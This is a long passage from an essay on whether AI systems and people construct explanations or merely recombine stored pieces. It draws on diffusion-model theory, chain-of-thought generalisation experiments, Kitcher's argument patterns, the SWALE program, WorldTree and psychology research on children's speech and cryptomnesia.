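Researchers can explain in detail how one kind of system, the diffusion model, joins stored pieces to generate images. During training, noise gradually covers each training image until nothing else is left, and the model learns to reverse this process. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) begins with the puzzle that a model which learned this task perfectly could never produce a new image.

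Let y be the current noisy image, x₁, x₂, … the training images, and a the fraction of the original image that remains, which rises from 0 to 1 as the noise clears. The perfect rule moves y towards

a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − axᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a²)) and the weights add up to 1.

Each weight wᵢ is the probability that y is a noisy version of xᵢ. The expression in brackets is a weighted average of the training images, as in the definition of the convex hull. As y gets closer to one training image, that image's weight grows and the rule pulls y towards it more strongly, until y becomes a copy of that image rather than a blend. A model that achieved its training objective perfectly would therefore only reproduce its training images.

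Real diffusion models do produce new pictures, so they must systematically miss the objective. Kamb and Ganguli trace this to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for image processing. The network uses only a small window around each pixel to update it (*locality*), and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture (*equivariance*). They worked out the best rule under both restrictions. It has the same form as the perfect rule, except that it compares the window around each pixel with patches from anywhere in any training image. Distant parts of the picture can therefore match patches from different images, which produces a mosaic. In the finished picture, each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

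Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The perfect rule can produce only those two. With windows of three by three pixels, the restricted rule can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. Broad stripes satisfy this condition, but a line one pixel wide doesn't. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with their size, and all of them are made entirely of patches from the training images.

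The theory predicts individual pictures as well as averages. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results. They had fitted only the window size to the networks, and this window shrinks as the noise clears. For networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and faces, the median r² (a score on which 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from about 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and the images. For faces, one of the two network designs needed a variant of the theory in which patches stay in their original positions.

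The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes, which include trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Late in the process the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a well-formed trouser leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

An explanation could go wrong in the same way. Consider this account of a meteor: "The meteor compresses the air ahead of it, and compressed air gets hot. Hot air expands. Air that expands cools down. The cool air then takes heat from the meteor." Each sentence is true under some conditions and follows naturally from the one before, so a reader who checks two sentences at a time will find nothing wrong. But the passage explains why the meteor gets *cold*. Air expands when something heats it, and it cools when it expands without being heated, but the passage treats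 these as the same expansion. The matcher could easily write this, because the word "air" appears in every sentence. The linker wouldn't, since she began with the hot meteor and asked at each step what would account for it.

Unlike these image models, language models use attention, so nothing in their design confines them to a small window. When Kamb and Ganguli applied their unmodified formula to an image model with attention, the median r² fell to about 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the rule that only copies training images. The attention model often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that the formula predicted. So patches explain part of what such a model does, but something else makes the parts fit together.

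Recombination can also be hierarchical. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) studies diffusion models on data with a grammar, in which small features combine into larger ones over several levels. The number of examples a model needs grows only as a power of the data's dimension, whereas the number needed to fill out a convex hull grows exponentially. A model that learns how parts make up wholes can therefore cover far more cases than lie within the convex hull of its training examples.

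### Does success collapse outside the training data?

The strongest sceptical evidence comes from an experiment that controlled everything the models learned from. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They suspected that the steps imitate patterns from training and that the imitation fails when questions differ from those in training. This is hard to test on an ordinary language model because nobody outside the company knows what was in the training data, so they trained their own models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters.

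The puzzles use two operations. *Substitution* replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and *rotation* moves the first letter to the end. Substitution turns ABCD into NOPQ, and rotation then turns that into OPQN. The models learned from examples that showed both steps. They got the whole chain right every time on combinations of operations that had occurred in training, but got 0.01 per cent right on a new combination of familiar operations. They got none right when the test included an operation that had never occurred in training.

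Looking at the steps and the answers separately makes the failure clearer:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute–substitute, substitute–rotate, rotate–substitute | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Substitute–rotate, rotate–substitute, rotate–rotate | Substitute–substitute | 100% | 0.01% |
| Substitute–rotate | Rotate–substitute | 0% | 100% |
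| Rotate–substitute | Substitute–rotate | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues think the models fall back on the most similar combination from training. Asked to rotate ABCD twice, such a model would correctly write BCDA and then substitute, because a substitution had always come next in training. In the last two rows, the models apply the operations in the order they learned instead of the order in the instruction. Their answers are still right, but only because the order doesn't affect the final string, so a test that scored only answers would have given the models full marks.

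This is clearly matching without sensitivity to fit, and it shows that written-out steps are weak evidence of reasoning. It is less clear how far this result extends. In the first row, only substitutions ever followed rotations in the training data, so a learner could have ignored the second instruction after every rotation and still fitted the data perfectly. With only two operations and three combinations, the models had little chance to discover that instructions combine freely. The score of zero for unfamiliar operations is even weaker evidence of a general limit, since a person who had never learned what an instruction meant couldn't follow it either.

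Zhao and colleagues also found that the models recovered quickly with further training, even when new-combination examples made up only about 0.015 per cent of the data. They interpret this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. The result fits at least as well with the view that the models already had the parts but lacked evidence about how to combine them.

The paper supports its experiments with a theorem that gives an upper limit on a model's expected error. The limit is the error on the training data, plus 2B times the distance between the training and test distributions, plus a term that shrinks with more data. B is the largest possible error on a single case. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For a combination that never occurred in training, the distance is 1, so the limit is above 2B, even though the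 error can never exceed B. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that performance will collapse on new combinations, and a model that handled all of them perfectly would also satisfy it. The distance is also the same for every unseen combination, however similar it is to familiar ones.

Most of the models in the study were small, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and were trained only on letter puzzles. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on two ordinary language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, after training them further on the puzzles, and accuracy fell in a similar way. That makes it harder to attribute the result to size alone. But they chose the puzzles because these models initially answered them at random, so the tests still measure what a model learns from a narrow set of examples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that natural language is richer than their puzzles,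 and that they can't measure how far a question lies from the training data of a commercial system.

Other controlled experiments have turned out differently. Millière and Buckner report work by Ahuja and colleagues on models trained only on text in which each verb is right next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. Those distances were well outside the training data but the grammatical structure was within it, so the models had apparently learned something closer to the structure than to the word order.

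## Explaining by filling in a template

An *explanatory template* is a stored explanation with open slots. It can cover cases that share almost no words with the ones it came from. Critics of language models usually say that filling in a template falls short of explaining, but some philosophers have argued that explaining consists in fitting a case into a reusable pattern. If these philosophers are right, a language model that fills in an explanatory template is doing what a physicist does when she explains the tides.

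### Kitcher's argument patterns

The view grew out of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 proposal that we explain an event by deducing it from premises that include at least one law of nature. One of Hempel's examples is a sample of mercury that expanded. Somebody had put it in hot water, mercury is a metal, and all metals expand when heated, so the mercury had to expand.

In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Kitcher kept the idea that explanations are arguments but required an explanatory argument to share its form with many others, so that a few forms account for a great many facts. He called such a form an *argument pattern*. It has three parts, which Valentino and Freitas (2022) illustrate with an example from genetics in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, a survey of theories of explanation for AI researchers.

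A *schematic sentence* is an ordinary sentence with some of its words replaced by letters. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for A develop P." (An allele is a version of a gene, and an organism is homozygous for it if it inherited that version from both parents.) Replacing more of the words gives "For all x, if x is O and A then x is P", which covers far more cases but gives far less information about each.

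The *filling instructions* state what may go in the slots. Here A has to be the name of an allele and P a bodily trait. Without them, "Organisms homozygous for Tuesday develop Belgium" would be a legitimate filling. The *classification* states which lines are premises, which ones follow from others, and by what rule. With two more lines about an individual organism, x, the schematic sentence becomes a complete, if very small, pattern:

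| Schematic sentence | Filled in | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organisms homozygous for A develop P. | Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia. | Premise |
| 2. x is homozygous for A. | Maria is homozygous for the sickling allele. | Premise |
| 3. x develops P. | Maria develops sickle-cell anaemia. | Follows from 1 and 2 by logic |

The same three lines explain why a child has cystic fibrosis if we change the allele, trait and name. Newton's law of gravitation gives a much more powerful pattern, because its filling instructions allow anything with mass, including the Moon and a falling apple. The best set of patterns yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, as long as they are also *stringent*, meaning hard to fill in.

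According to AcaWiki's *Explanatory Unification*, a summary of the 1981 paper, Kitcher thinks of science as providing a reserve of explanatory arguments that we draw on when we need one. An argument that fits no pattern already in that reserve therefore explains nothing, however original it is. So the reuse that critics cite when they call a text parroting is necessary for the text to be an explanation.

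But this helps language models less than it seems to. Kitcher's store belongs to a science at a particular time, not to anyone's memory, and his test applies only to arguments. The four pupils who handed in the same paragraph about the meteor therefore all pass or all fail. Someone who accepts Kitcher's account can say that the matcher's paragraph is a genuine explanation and still deny that he constructed it. Someone also had to come up with the patterns in the store. When Newton first explained the tides and the planets with one law, he had no such pattern to fill in.

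### Patterns that unify without explaining

A single pattern can derive more conclusions than all of Kitcher's patterns. Its only premise is α, its conclusion is also α, and its filling instructions allow α to be any statement that scientists accept. With this pattern we can derive the whole of science, including "Maria develops sickle-cell anaemia, because Maria develops sickle-cell anaemia." The stringency requirement is meant to exclude such a pattern because it puts so little restriction on what can fill it. That seems right, but it means that we can't measure unifying power just by counting patterns and conclusions.

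Stringency doesn't rule out patterns that merely classify things. The pattern "x is a mammal, all mammals have hair, so x has hair" covers thousands of species and has strict filling instructions. We learn from it that hair on a bat is normal for a mammal, but somebody who asks why bats have hair probably wants to know what the hair does or how it evolved. In *Explanatory unification and conceptualization*, Petkov lists the difficulty of telling explanation from mere classification among the main criticisms of the account, then proposes a way to repair it.

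Patterns can also include things that make no difference. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), retells the case of a magician who casts a spell on some table salt. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this salt will dissolve, but the spell has nothing to do with it. In this case, Kitcher's account correctly excludes the spell from the explanation, because a pattern for ordinary salt also covers the enchanted salt and needs one premise fewer.

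The flagpole case is harder. If a pole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the shadow is 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. This derivation explains the length of the shadow. We can also use the same law to derive the pole's height from its shadow, as 17.3 × tan 30°, or 10 metres. The second derivation is just as valid, and we could use it to measure the pole, but nobody thinks that the pole is 10 metres high *because* its shadow is 17.3 metres long. Kitcher credits the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger with raising this kind of case against Hempel in the 1960s.

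Kitcher's own answer, as Valentino and Freitas summarize it, is that patterns that reverse cause and effect generally yield fewer conclusions. We can derive heights from shadows only for things that stand in the sun. If we derive the sizes of things from how they came to be, we also cover poles at night and tables indoors, so we can drop the shadow pattern without losing anything. A critic can reply that every object has a shadow that it *would* cast if the sun shone on it from 30 degrees, and a pattern that uses these possible shadows covers the tables as well. Kitcher's defender then needs another reason to drop the shadow pattern. The obvious one is that shadows don't make poles tall, but Kitcher hoped to get that kind of causal fact out of unification, from which he held that "nothing less than the causal structure of the world" emerges in the end.

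The length of a tower's shadow can sometimes help explain the tower's height. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a tower whose builder wanted its shadow to reach a certain length at a certain time of day. Kitcher replies that the shadow's length helps only by giving us information about the builder's plans. A full answer would derive the height from those plans, from how well the builder carried them out, and from the fact that the tower stayed up. Whether "because the shadow is 17.3 metres long" is a good answer therefore depends on the tower, and somebody who has only the template can't tell when it is.

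### Tracking what depends on what

Wesley Salmon concluded that an explanation of an event has to cite part of its causal history. On his theory, one event is relevant to another only if it changes the other's probability and a series of causal processes and interactions leads from the first to the second. When a cue ball hits a stationary ball, the collision connects the movement of the stick to the movement of the second ball. The light that the pole blocks and the light that passes it likewise connect the pole to its shadow. No such series leads from the shadow to the height of the pole.

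The notion of a causal process proved difficult, and later philosophers proposed other theories of causation. James Woodward based his on what would happen if somebody intervened. Sawing two metres off the pole would shorten the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on part of it would leave the pole unchanged. On this view, a filled-in template explains if it gives correct answers about what would happen under such interventions.

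This puts a condition on templates but doesn't rule them out. The pattern "x falls towards a planet or moon, compresses the gas ahead of it, and gets hot" works for a meteor above the Earth but fails for a rock above the Moon. We could repair it by adding a filling instruction that x has to fall through an atmosphere, but then whoever fills it in must find out whether there is one. A template can specify in advance much of what depends on what, but somebody still has to check it against the case.

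Valentino and Freitas report that philosophers now tend to see the two accounts as complementary. One pattern can cover many different events because they have the same kind of cause. In a sample of 50 explanations from a biology textbook, they found that 75 per cent described a process or mechanism, 73 per cent included definitions, 71 per cent described a direct causal interaction, and only 8 per cent included statements about probabilities. So people who write explanations for students mostly cite causes, along with a good deal of material that connects the causes to the words of the question.

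Scientists also have to find mechanisms that no existing template covers. Lindley Darden, a philosopher of biology, has described several ways they do this. They may fill in an abstract schema, which is close to what Kitcher had in mind. They may also assemble a mechanism from *modules*, groups of parts that they know do a certain job elsewhere. Or they may reason forwards and backwards from the steps they know to the missing ones.

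Suppose a biologist wants to know how a steroid hormone changes which proteins a cell makes. She knows that small molecules that dissolve in fat can pass through a cell's membrane, that receptors bind to particular molecules, and that some proteins switch genes on when they attach to DNA. She proposes that the hormone passes through the membrane and binds to a receptor inside the cell, and that the two together switch on a gene. All three modules come from earlier work, but she puts them in order and checks that each step produces the conditions the next one needs. The same sequence would fail this check for insulin, which doesn't dissolve in fat, so there she has to replace the first step with a receptor on the outside of the cell. If biologists come up with new mechanisms this way, then recombining stored pieces can be a way of discovering something.

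### A racehorse and a jogger

In the 1980s, Alex Kass, David Leake and Christopher Owens wrote a program at Yale that explained things in roughly this way, with Roger Schank and Christopher Riesbeck as advisers. They named it SWALE after a racehorse that was the best three-year-old in training in 1984. Swale died in his stall a few days after a major victory, and nobody ever found out why.

*Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer* (Schank and Leake, 1989) describes what SWALE stores as "fossilized explanations". Each one, called an explanation pattern, contains the kind of surprise it explains, the circumstances in which it probably applies, and a chain of beliefs that leads to the event. In "killed for the insurance money", for example, the chain begins with a beneficiary who dislikes the policyholder and wants a lot of money, and ends with a murder.

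The program first tries to fit each new fact into what it has in memory. In its outline of a racehorse's life, the horse races for a few years, spends some years at a stud farm and then dies, so the program classifies Swale's death as premature. It then searches for stored explanations of premature deaths, evaluates each candidate, and adapts those that don't fit, which Schank and Leake call "tweaking". Finally, it stores the explanation it accepts.

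The search began with animals that die under the wheels of a car, but that explanation failed because racehorses have constant supervision. SWALE then looked for ways in which Swale was unusual. He had been in excellent physical condition, and under "death" and "good condition" it had filed the story of Jim Fixx, a well-known runner whose jogging had overtaxed a hereditary heart defect. When that explanation needed an assumption that the program couldn't confirm, it went on to an old wives' tale. The main candidates ended up as follows:

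| Stored explanation | Why it didn't fit | Adapted version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jogging overtaxed a heart defect | Joggers are human | Racing overtaxed a heart defect | Accepted |
| Too much sex will kill you | Racehorses don't breed until they retire | Swale thought about the stud farm and had a heart attack from excitement | Possible, but nothing confirms the excitement |
| The same | The same | The thought depressed him and he killed himself | Rejected, because the program assumes that animals can't foresee what they haven't yet experienced |
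| The same | The same | The thought distracted him and he had an accident | Rejected, because of the supervision |

The step from Fixx to Swale shows most clearly how SWALE adapts a stored explanation. In the stored chain, jogging leads to running, running leads to exertion, and exertion combined with a weak heart leads to death. Jogging's only role is to account for the running, so SWALE searched the other things Swale regularly did for one that would also account for it. It had two stored, racing and eating oats. Only racing accounts for running, so SWALE replaced jogging with racing.

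A program that matched words could have replaced "man" with "horse" and produced a horse that jogs. SWALE could do better because it had stored the reasons along with the explanation. Kass (1991), in *Adaptation Strategies for Case-Based Plan Recognition*, argues that both of the usual alternatives fail. If a program builds every explanation from basic rules, it repeats the same laborious work each time and has far too many chains to try. If it only retrieves ready-made explanations, it fails as soon as a case differs slightly from what it has stored. His related program, ABE, adapts its explanations by substituting something with the same causal role, generalizing an over-specific explanation, or adding a missing part.

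After accepting the explanation of Swale's death, SWALE compared it with the story of Jim Fixx and stored a version that covers any kind of physical exertion. When it later processed a story about Last Chance Louie, a racehorse who died a few weeks after the Kentucky Derby, it retrieved this version and applied it unchanged.

Schank and Leake conclude that creativity comes in degrees. At one end of their spectrum, an explainer applies a pattern that fits perfectly, as with Last Chance Louie, which involves no creativity. At the other end, the explainer takes an unsuitable pattern and revises it completely. The SWALE Project's *Creativity by Case-Based Reasoning (CBR)*, a web page that Leake maintains, repeats the claim. If the claim is correct, no point on the spectrum separates reusing an old explanation from constructing a new one. Even in a complete revision, the replacement parts come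 from memory. Explanations along the spectrum differ in how much of the old explanation survives and how much work it takes to make the rest fit.

The program is weak evidence for such a general claim. Its developers say it had a limited range of patterns and only a few strategies for adapting them. People had written all of these in advance, along with the facts that racing involves running and that horses don't eat in restaurants, so much of the ingenuity may be theirs. No one can check the answer either, because SWALE had no evidence that Swale had a weak heart and the true cause is unknown. But the program shows, step by step, that recombination can respond to causes. If racing had not been on the list of things Swale did, the tweak from Jim Fixx would have failed, as it did with the oats.

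### Five thousand explanations from one store

SWALE worked with a handful of stories. *WorldTree V2*, the collection that contains the meteor question, allows a much larger test of how many explanations can be built from a shared set of pieces. Xie and colleagues report 5,114 explanations that draw on a store of 9,216 facts, of which only 7,737 appear in any explanation. The explanations use 5.6 facts each on average, or about 28,600 in total counting repeats, so each fact that appears is used 3.7 times on average.

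The distribution around this average is very uneven. One fact, "an animal is a kind of organism", occurs in 179 explanations, while a great many occur in only one. The need for new facts also declined as the number of questions grew. Xie and colleagues estimate that between 14,000 and 25,000 facts would be enough to cover nearly all questions on school science exams at this level.

They also extracted 344 larger patterns, averaging 11 slots and 26 constraints on which facts can fill them together. The pattern for changes of state has 38 slots. If one slot contains "melting means changing from a solid to a liquid", a connected slot can take "water in the solid state is called ice", because both mention solids. A fact about freezing can't be combined with one about steam, because freezing starts from a liquid and steam is a gas. These constraints resemble Kitcher's filling instructions, but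 they work by matching words in particular columns of a table. Thiem and Jansen (2019), in *Extracting Common Inference Patterns from Semi-Structured Explanations*, had earlier extracted 67 such patterns from the questions about matter alone.

Patterns taken from some explanations can also supply parts for others. In *A Study of Automatically Acquiring Explanatory Inference Patterns from Corpora of Explanations*, Jansen (2017) found that explanations not used in the extraction can in principle be rebuilt by combining several patterns, then adapting them or adding facts. The study shows that the right pieces exist and can fit together, but not that a program could find them without the finished explanation as a guide. Jansen notes that programs at the time tended to wander off topic when they combined more than two facts.

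Valentino and Freitas connect these numbers to Kitcher. Leaving out facts that only supply background or link up vocabulary, they found that a few central sentences recur often. The most frequent, on boiling and evaporation, is central to 33 explanations. The sentences that recur most also tend to share the fewest words with the questions they help explain. Valentino and Freitas take this as a sign of unifying power, because an abstract sentence about substances can cover questions about puddles, kettles and wet laundry. The trend probably also has a simpler cause. No sentence can share many words with 33 differently worded questions, so we should expect some such trend among frequently used sentences. Frequent use also doesn't establish explanatory power, since the most frequent sentence overall is "An animal is a kind of organism", which explains almost nothing by itself.

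The larger problem is that the instructions for *WorldTree V2* required annotators to reuse existing facts where they could, whereas Valentino and Freitas describe unification as emerging in such collections even when nobody intends it. The annotators also had a search tool for finding existing facts and worked through questions on similar topics in blocks. The figure of 179 therefore reflects the instructions as well as the subject, and we can't infer from it that people reuse facts this often when they explain things spontaneously. The collection does show that people who were trying to reuse facts could explain thousands of questions from one fairly small store.

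### Choosing six facts

Having the right pieces in store is a long way from having an explanation. The number of ways to choose six different facts from 9,216, ignoring their order, is

(9,216 × 9,215 × 9,214 × 9,213 × 9,212 × 9,211) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.5 × 10^20.

Almost none of these sets explains anything. A typical one might put the melting point of oxygen next to a fact about turtles. Even if a billion of them were good explanations, they would make up only one in 850 billion, and a computer testing a million sets per second would need about 27 million years to check them all. So when a system regularly picks a set that explains what was asked, saying that it only recombined stored facts leaves out nearly all of what needs explaining, which is how it picks the set.

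Templates would greatly reduce the number of possible combinations. Suppose each of the 344 patterns had six slots and ten suitable facts for each slot. There would then be 344 × 10^6, or 344 million, ways to fill them in, about 2.5 trillion times fewer than before. But somebody would still have to pick the right pattern and fillings for the question.

Shared words are a poor guide to that choice. When Xie and colleagues ranked every fact in the store by the words it shared with the meteor question, the five facts in the annotators' explanation came 1st, 7th, 137th, 215th and 8,650th. The top five therefore included only one of them, and finding all five would have meant reading 94 per cent of the store.

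Researchers score such a ranking by its *average precision*. At each correct fact, we divide the number of correct facts so far by the rank that we have reached, and then we take the average:

(1/1 + 2/7 + 3/137 + 4/215 + 5/8,650) / 5 ≈ 0.27.

A perfect ranking scores 1. The meteor was a fairly typical case, since the average over all the test questions was 0.29.

The same study tested BERT, a 2018 language model, after training it on the annotators' explanations. It scored 0.52, and its first choice was correct for 72 per cent of the questions. On the earlier version of the collection, a system of several BERT models trained on short chains of connected facts did even better. Training a model on which facts belong together therefore helps much more than counting the words they share.

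All of these results date from 2020 or before, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Today's leading language models routinely answer school questions at this level and write out the reasons. They compose sentences instead of ranking a fixed list, so we can't score them on the same scale. The scale is also an imperfect measure of explaining. On the meteor question, a system would have lost marks for highly ranking a fact about heat passing from the air to the rock, even though this fact supplies a step that the annotators left out.

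## The argument that human explainers recombine too

If people normally explain things with pieces they already have, it seems unfair to dismiss a language model's explanation because the model did the same. The full argument has four lines:

1. People produce their explanations by recombining learned fragments.
2. So if recombining learned fragments rules out constructing an explanation, people do not construct explanations.
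3. People do construct explanations.
4. Therefore, recombining learned fragments does not rule out constructing an explanation.

Line 2 follows from line 1, and line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject line 1 or line 3.

Line 1 is a claim about everyone who has ever explained anything, but the argument needs only one explanation that somebody constructed by recombining. A good candidate is the explanation a biologist gives after working out how a steroid hormone acts from three known modules. The same explanation has to be both recombined and constructed. If people recombine in some explanations and construct others in a different way, the conclusion doesn't follow, however common recombining is.

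Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known version in December 2022, a few days after the company released ChatGPT. He wrote on Twitter that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". His argument is incomplete because it leaves out line 3. Someone could agree with Altman and conclude that neither people nor models ever construct anything. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a related point with more care. When critics call a language model "just" a next-token predictor, he asks what they are "just", since a person can accurately be described as "a bundle of neurons".

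In a 2023 New York magazine profile, Bender answered that people who badly want to believe in intelligent models will lower their view of themselves to match what the models can do. That is a fair reply to Altman, but it doesn't address an argument that includes line 3, which assumes that people deserve credit for their explanations. In a New York Times essay the same year, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull attacked line 1 instead. They argued that the human mind works with small amounts of information and looks for explanations, whereas programs like ChatGPT find patterns in enormous amounts of data. People do learn from far less text, but this is a difference in how they acquire their pieces. Someone who learned about compressed gases in a single lesson still reuses that lesson when she explains the meteor.

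### New sentences from old ones

In *Two-year-old children's production of multiword utterances*, Lieven, Salomo and Tomasello (2009) measured how much two-year-olds recombine their own earlier speech. They recorded four children in England for about five hours a week over six weeks. They then took each child's different utterances of two or more words from the last two hours and looked for the pieces in what that child had said before. To rebuild an utterance from these pieces, they could only put a word or phrase into the slot of an earlier pattern, provided it was the same broad kind of thing as the earlier fillers, or add one at either end. They repeated the analysis for one child, Brian, at later ages.

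| New utterance | What the child had said before | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| "A baby dragon" (Fraser) | "a baby ___" 7 times, "dragon" 18 times | 1 |
| "I can't see it" (Annie) | "I can't ___ it" 17 times, "see" 47 times | 1 |
| "No press the yellow one" (Brian, seven months later) | "no ___ the ___" 7 times, "press" 5 times, "yellow one" 17 times | 2 |

At age two, the children could have built 85 per cent of their utterances from earlier ones in this way, and 70 per cent were exact repeats or only one operation away. The recordings captured perhaps 7 to 10 per cent of what the children said, so some of the remaining utterances probably came from earlier ones that were not recorded.

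These percentages depend heavily on which operations the method allows. An earlier version allowed five, including rearranging words, and could trace every utterance, so the researchers reduced the number. Anyone who wants to show that a language model's sentences are all second-hand faces the same problem, because any sentence can be traced to earlier ones if enough edits are permitted.

It is also unclear how adults would compare. In the earlier study, *Early syntactic creativity* (2003), 26 per cent of one child's new utterances needed more than one operation. The mother's utterances needed several operations much more often, but the comparison didn't control for vocabulary or sentence length.

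Lieven and colleagues deny that their operations describe how the children actually built their sentences. When Annie said "Where's Mummy?", she was repeating something she had said before, but the sentence also fits her pattern "Where's ___?", and the transcripts don't show which she used. The study therefore shows that recombining *could* have produced most of what the children said. It also doesn't address how the children chose the pieces. Annie had already filled the slot in "I can't ___ it" with "do", "sing", "reach" and "open". When she said "I can't see it", she presumably chose "see" because there was something she couldn't see.

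### Explanations from small pieces

"A baby dragon" isn't an explanation, so line 1 needs evidence about explanations. Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, published some in 1993. He gave students simple physical situations and asked them to explain what happens. He concluded that beginners answer from a large stock of small intuitive ideas, which he called *phenomenological primitives* or p-prims, rather than from a mistaken theory of physics. Different situations bring different p-prims to mind. If you ask beginners why a book on a table doesn't fall, they may say that the table is in the way and think this needs no further explanation.

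Another p-prim is that more effort brings more result, and more resistance brings less. One of diSessa's examples is the pitch of a vacuum cleaner when someone covers the nozzle with a hand. Someone who expects the pitch to fall can say that the hand makes it harder for the motor to turn, while someone who knows that it rises can say that the motor works harder to overcome the hand. The same p-prim supports both explanations, and both are wrong about the cause. The pitch rises because the fan has less air to move when the nozzle is blocked, so the motor speeds up.

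That recombination is rather poor, since the speaker can adapt the idea to whichever result she expects. But people can also build something correct from such pieces. diSessa (2017) describes students who used intuitive ideas documented in earlier research to develop a model of equilibration, the process by which things at different temperatures approach the same one. The idea about effort and result could be useful here, because a cold drink does warm up faster when the difference in temperature is bigger. diSessa (2018) considers "misconceptions" a misleading name for ideas like these, and the students' success is a good reason to agree. He also argues that his theory explains their learning better than two rival theories do, though he is not a neutral judge.

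In *Conceptual resources for learning science*, Taber (2008) distinguishes stable ideas a learner is committed to from passing thoughts the learner comes up with when nothing in memory matches the question. So even with human pupils, researchers have to work out whether a pupil already had an answer or assembled it on the spot.

### Explanations people thought they had

People are often wrong about whether they have an explanation stored in memory. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain.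 People overestimated themselves more about mechanisms than about film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Anyone with a complete explanation of the zipper in memory could have recited it. The fall in ratings suggests that many participants found they had no such explanation and had to put one together. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) describes people as having skeletal frameworks of expectations instead, which constrain the richer theories they make up as they go. This supports line 1, or something close to it.

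It also casts doubt on line 3. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, calls lay people's explanations coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. If what people put together is bad enough, they deserve little credit for it. But the experiment doesn't show that everybody's explanations are bad, and line 3 requires only that some are good.

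The fall in ratings is also harder to interpret than it first seemed. In the three experiments of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also gave lower ratings to their understanding of something unrelated, such as how snow forms. Discovering a gap in their knowledge of zippers can't fully explain the lower rating for snow. Most people can use a zipper, and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may take "How does this work?" as a question about how to use it.

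### Ideas people took for their own

A person who gives a good explanation may be wrong to think they worked it out. In 1989, the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied *cryptomnesia*, which is mistaking a remembered idea for a new one. According to a post on the website of SMU, a university in Texas, people in groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, until each had named four of every kind. They then wrote down the items they had named, followed by four new ones of each kind. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes a book by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, which reports that 75 per cent of participants claimed at least one item that someone else had named, and 70 per cent gave at least one "new" item that had already been named.

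These figures sound worse than they are, because even a fairly low error rate is enough for most people to repeat somebody else's item at least once. In *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, Elliman (2009) reports that people did so in the second task only 9 per cent of the time. Each person had to give 16 new answers. If each answer independently has a 9 per cent chance of being somebody else's, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.91^16, or about 78 per cent.

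Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, add that Brown and Murphy required a fixed number of answers in the recall task, so some people may have filled the last lines with items they knew weren't theirs. In their own experiments, which didn't require this, Hollins and colleagues found that people still included their partner's ideas when recalling their own, but more often included their own ideas when recalling their partner's.

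Naming a sport is very different from explaining something, and the number of sports is limited. When participants in *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (1998) had to make up fictitious items, they didn't repeat earlier ones. Elliman describes an experiment by Bink and colleagues that is closer to explaining. People heard proposals for reducing traffic accidents and later had to think of new ones. They offered old proposals as their own at a rate of 13 per cent if they believed the proposals came from town planners, and 8 per cent if they believed they came from students.

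So a person can sincerely report having worked something out when they are reciting it. This matters for line 3, because such reports are often the only evidence we have. At these rates, though, most of the ideas that people believed to be new were not copies of the ones they had just heard. Some of the mistakes are also partly justified. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, people who had improved another person's idea, and so had done some of the work, later claimed it as their own twice as often.

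### Telling and reworking

Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who studied how children and adults write, distinguished *knowledge telling* from *knowledge transforming* in their 1987 book on the psychology of writing. Both are ways people write, but the difference between them resembles the one critics draw between people and machines. A writer who is telling uses the topic and the kind of text to bring something to mind, checks that it roughly belongs, writes it down, and uses it to bring up the next thing. She stops when nothing more comes to mind. A writer who is transforming treats the text as a problem to solve. In trying to convince a reader, she may find that she doesn't know quite what she means, so she has to change the idea as well as the wording.

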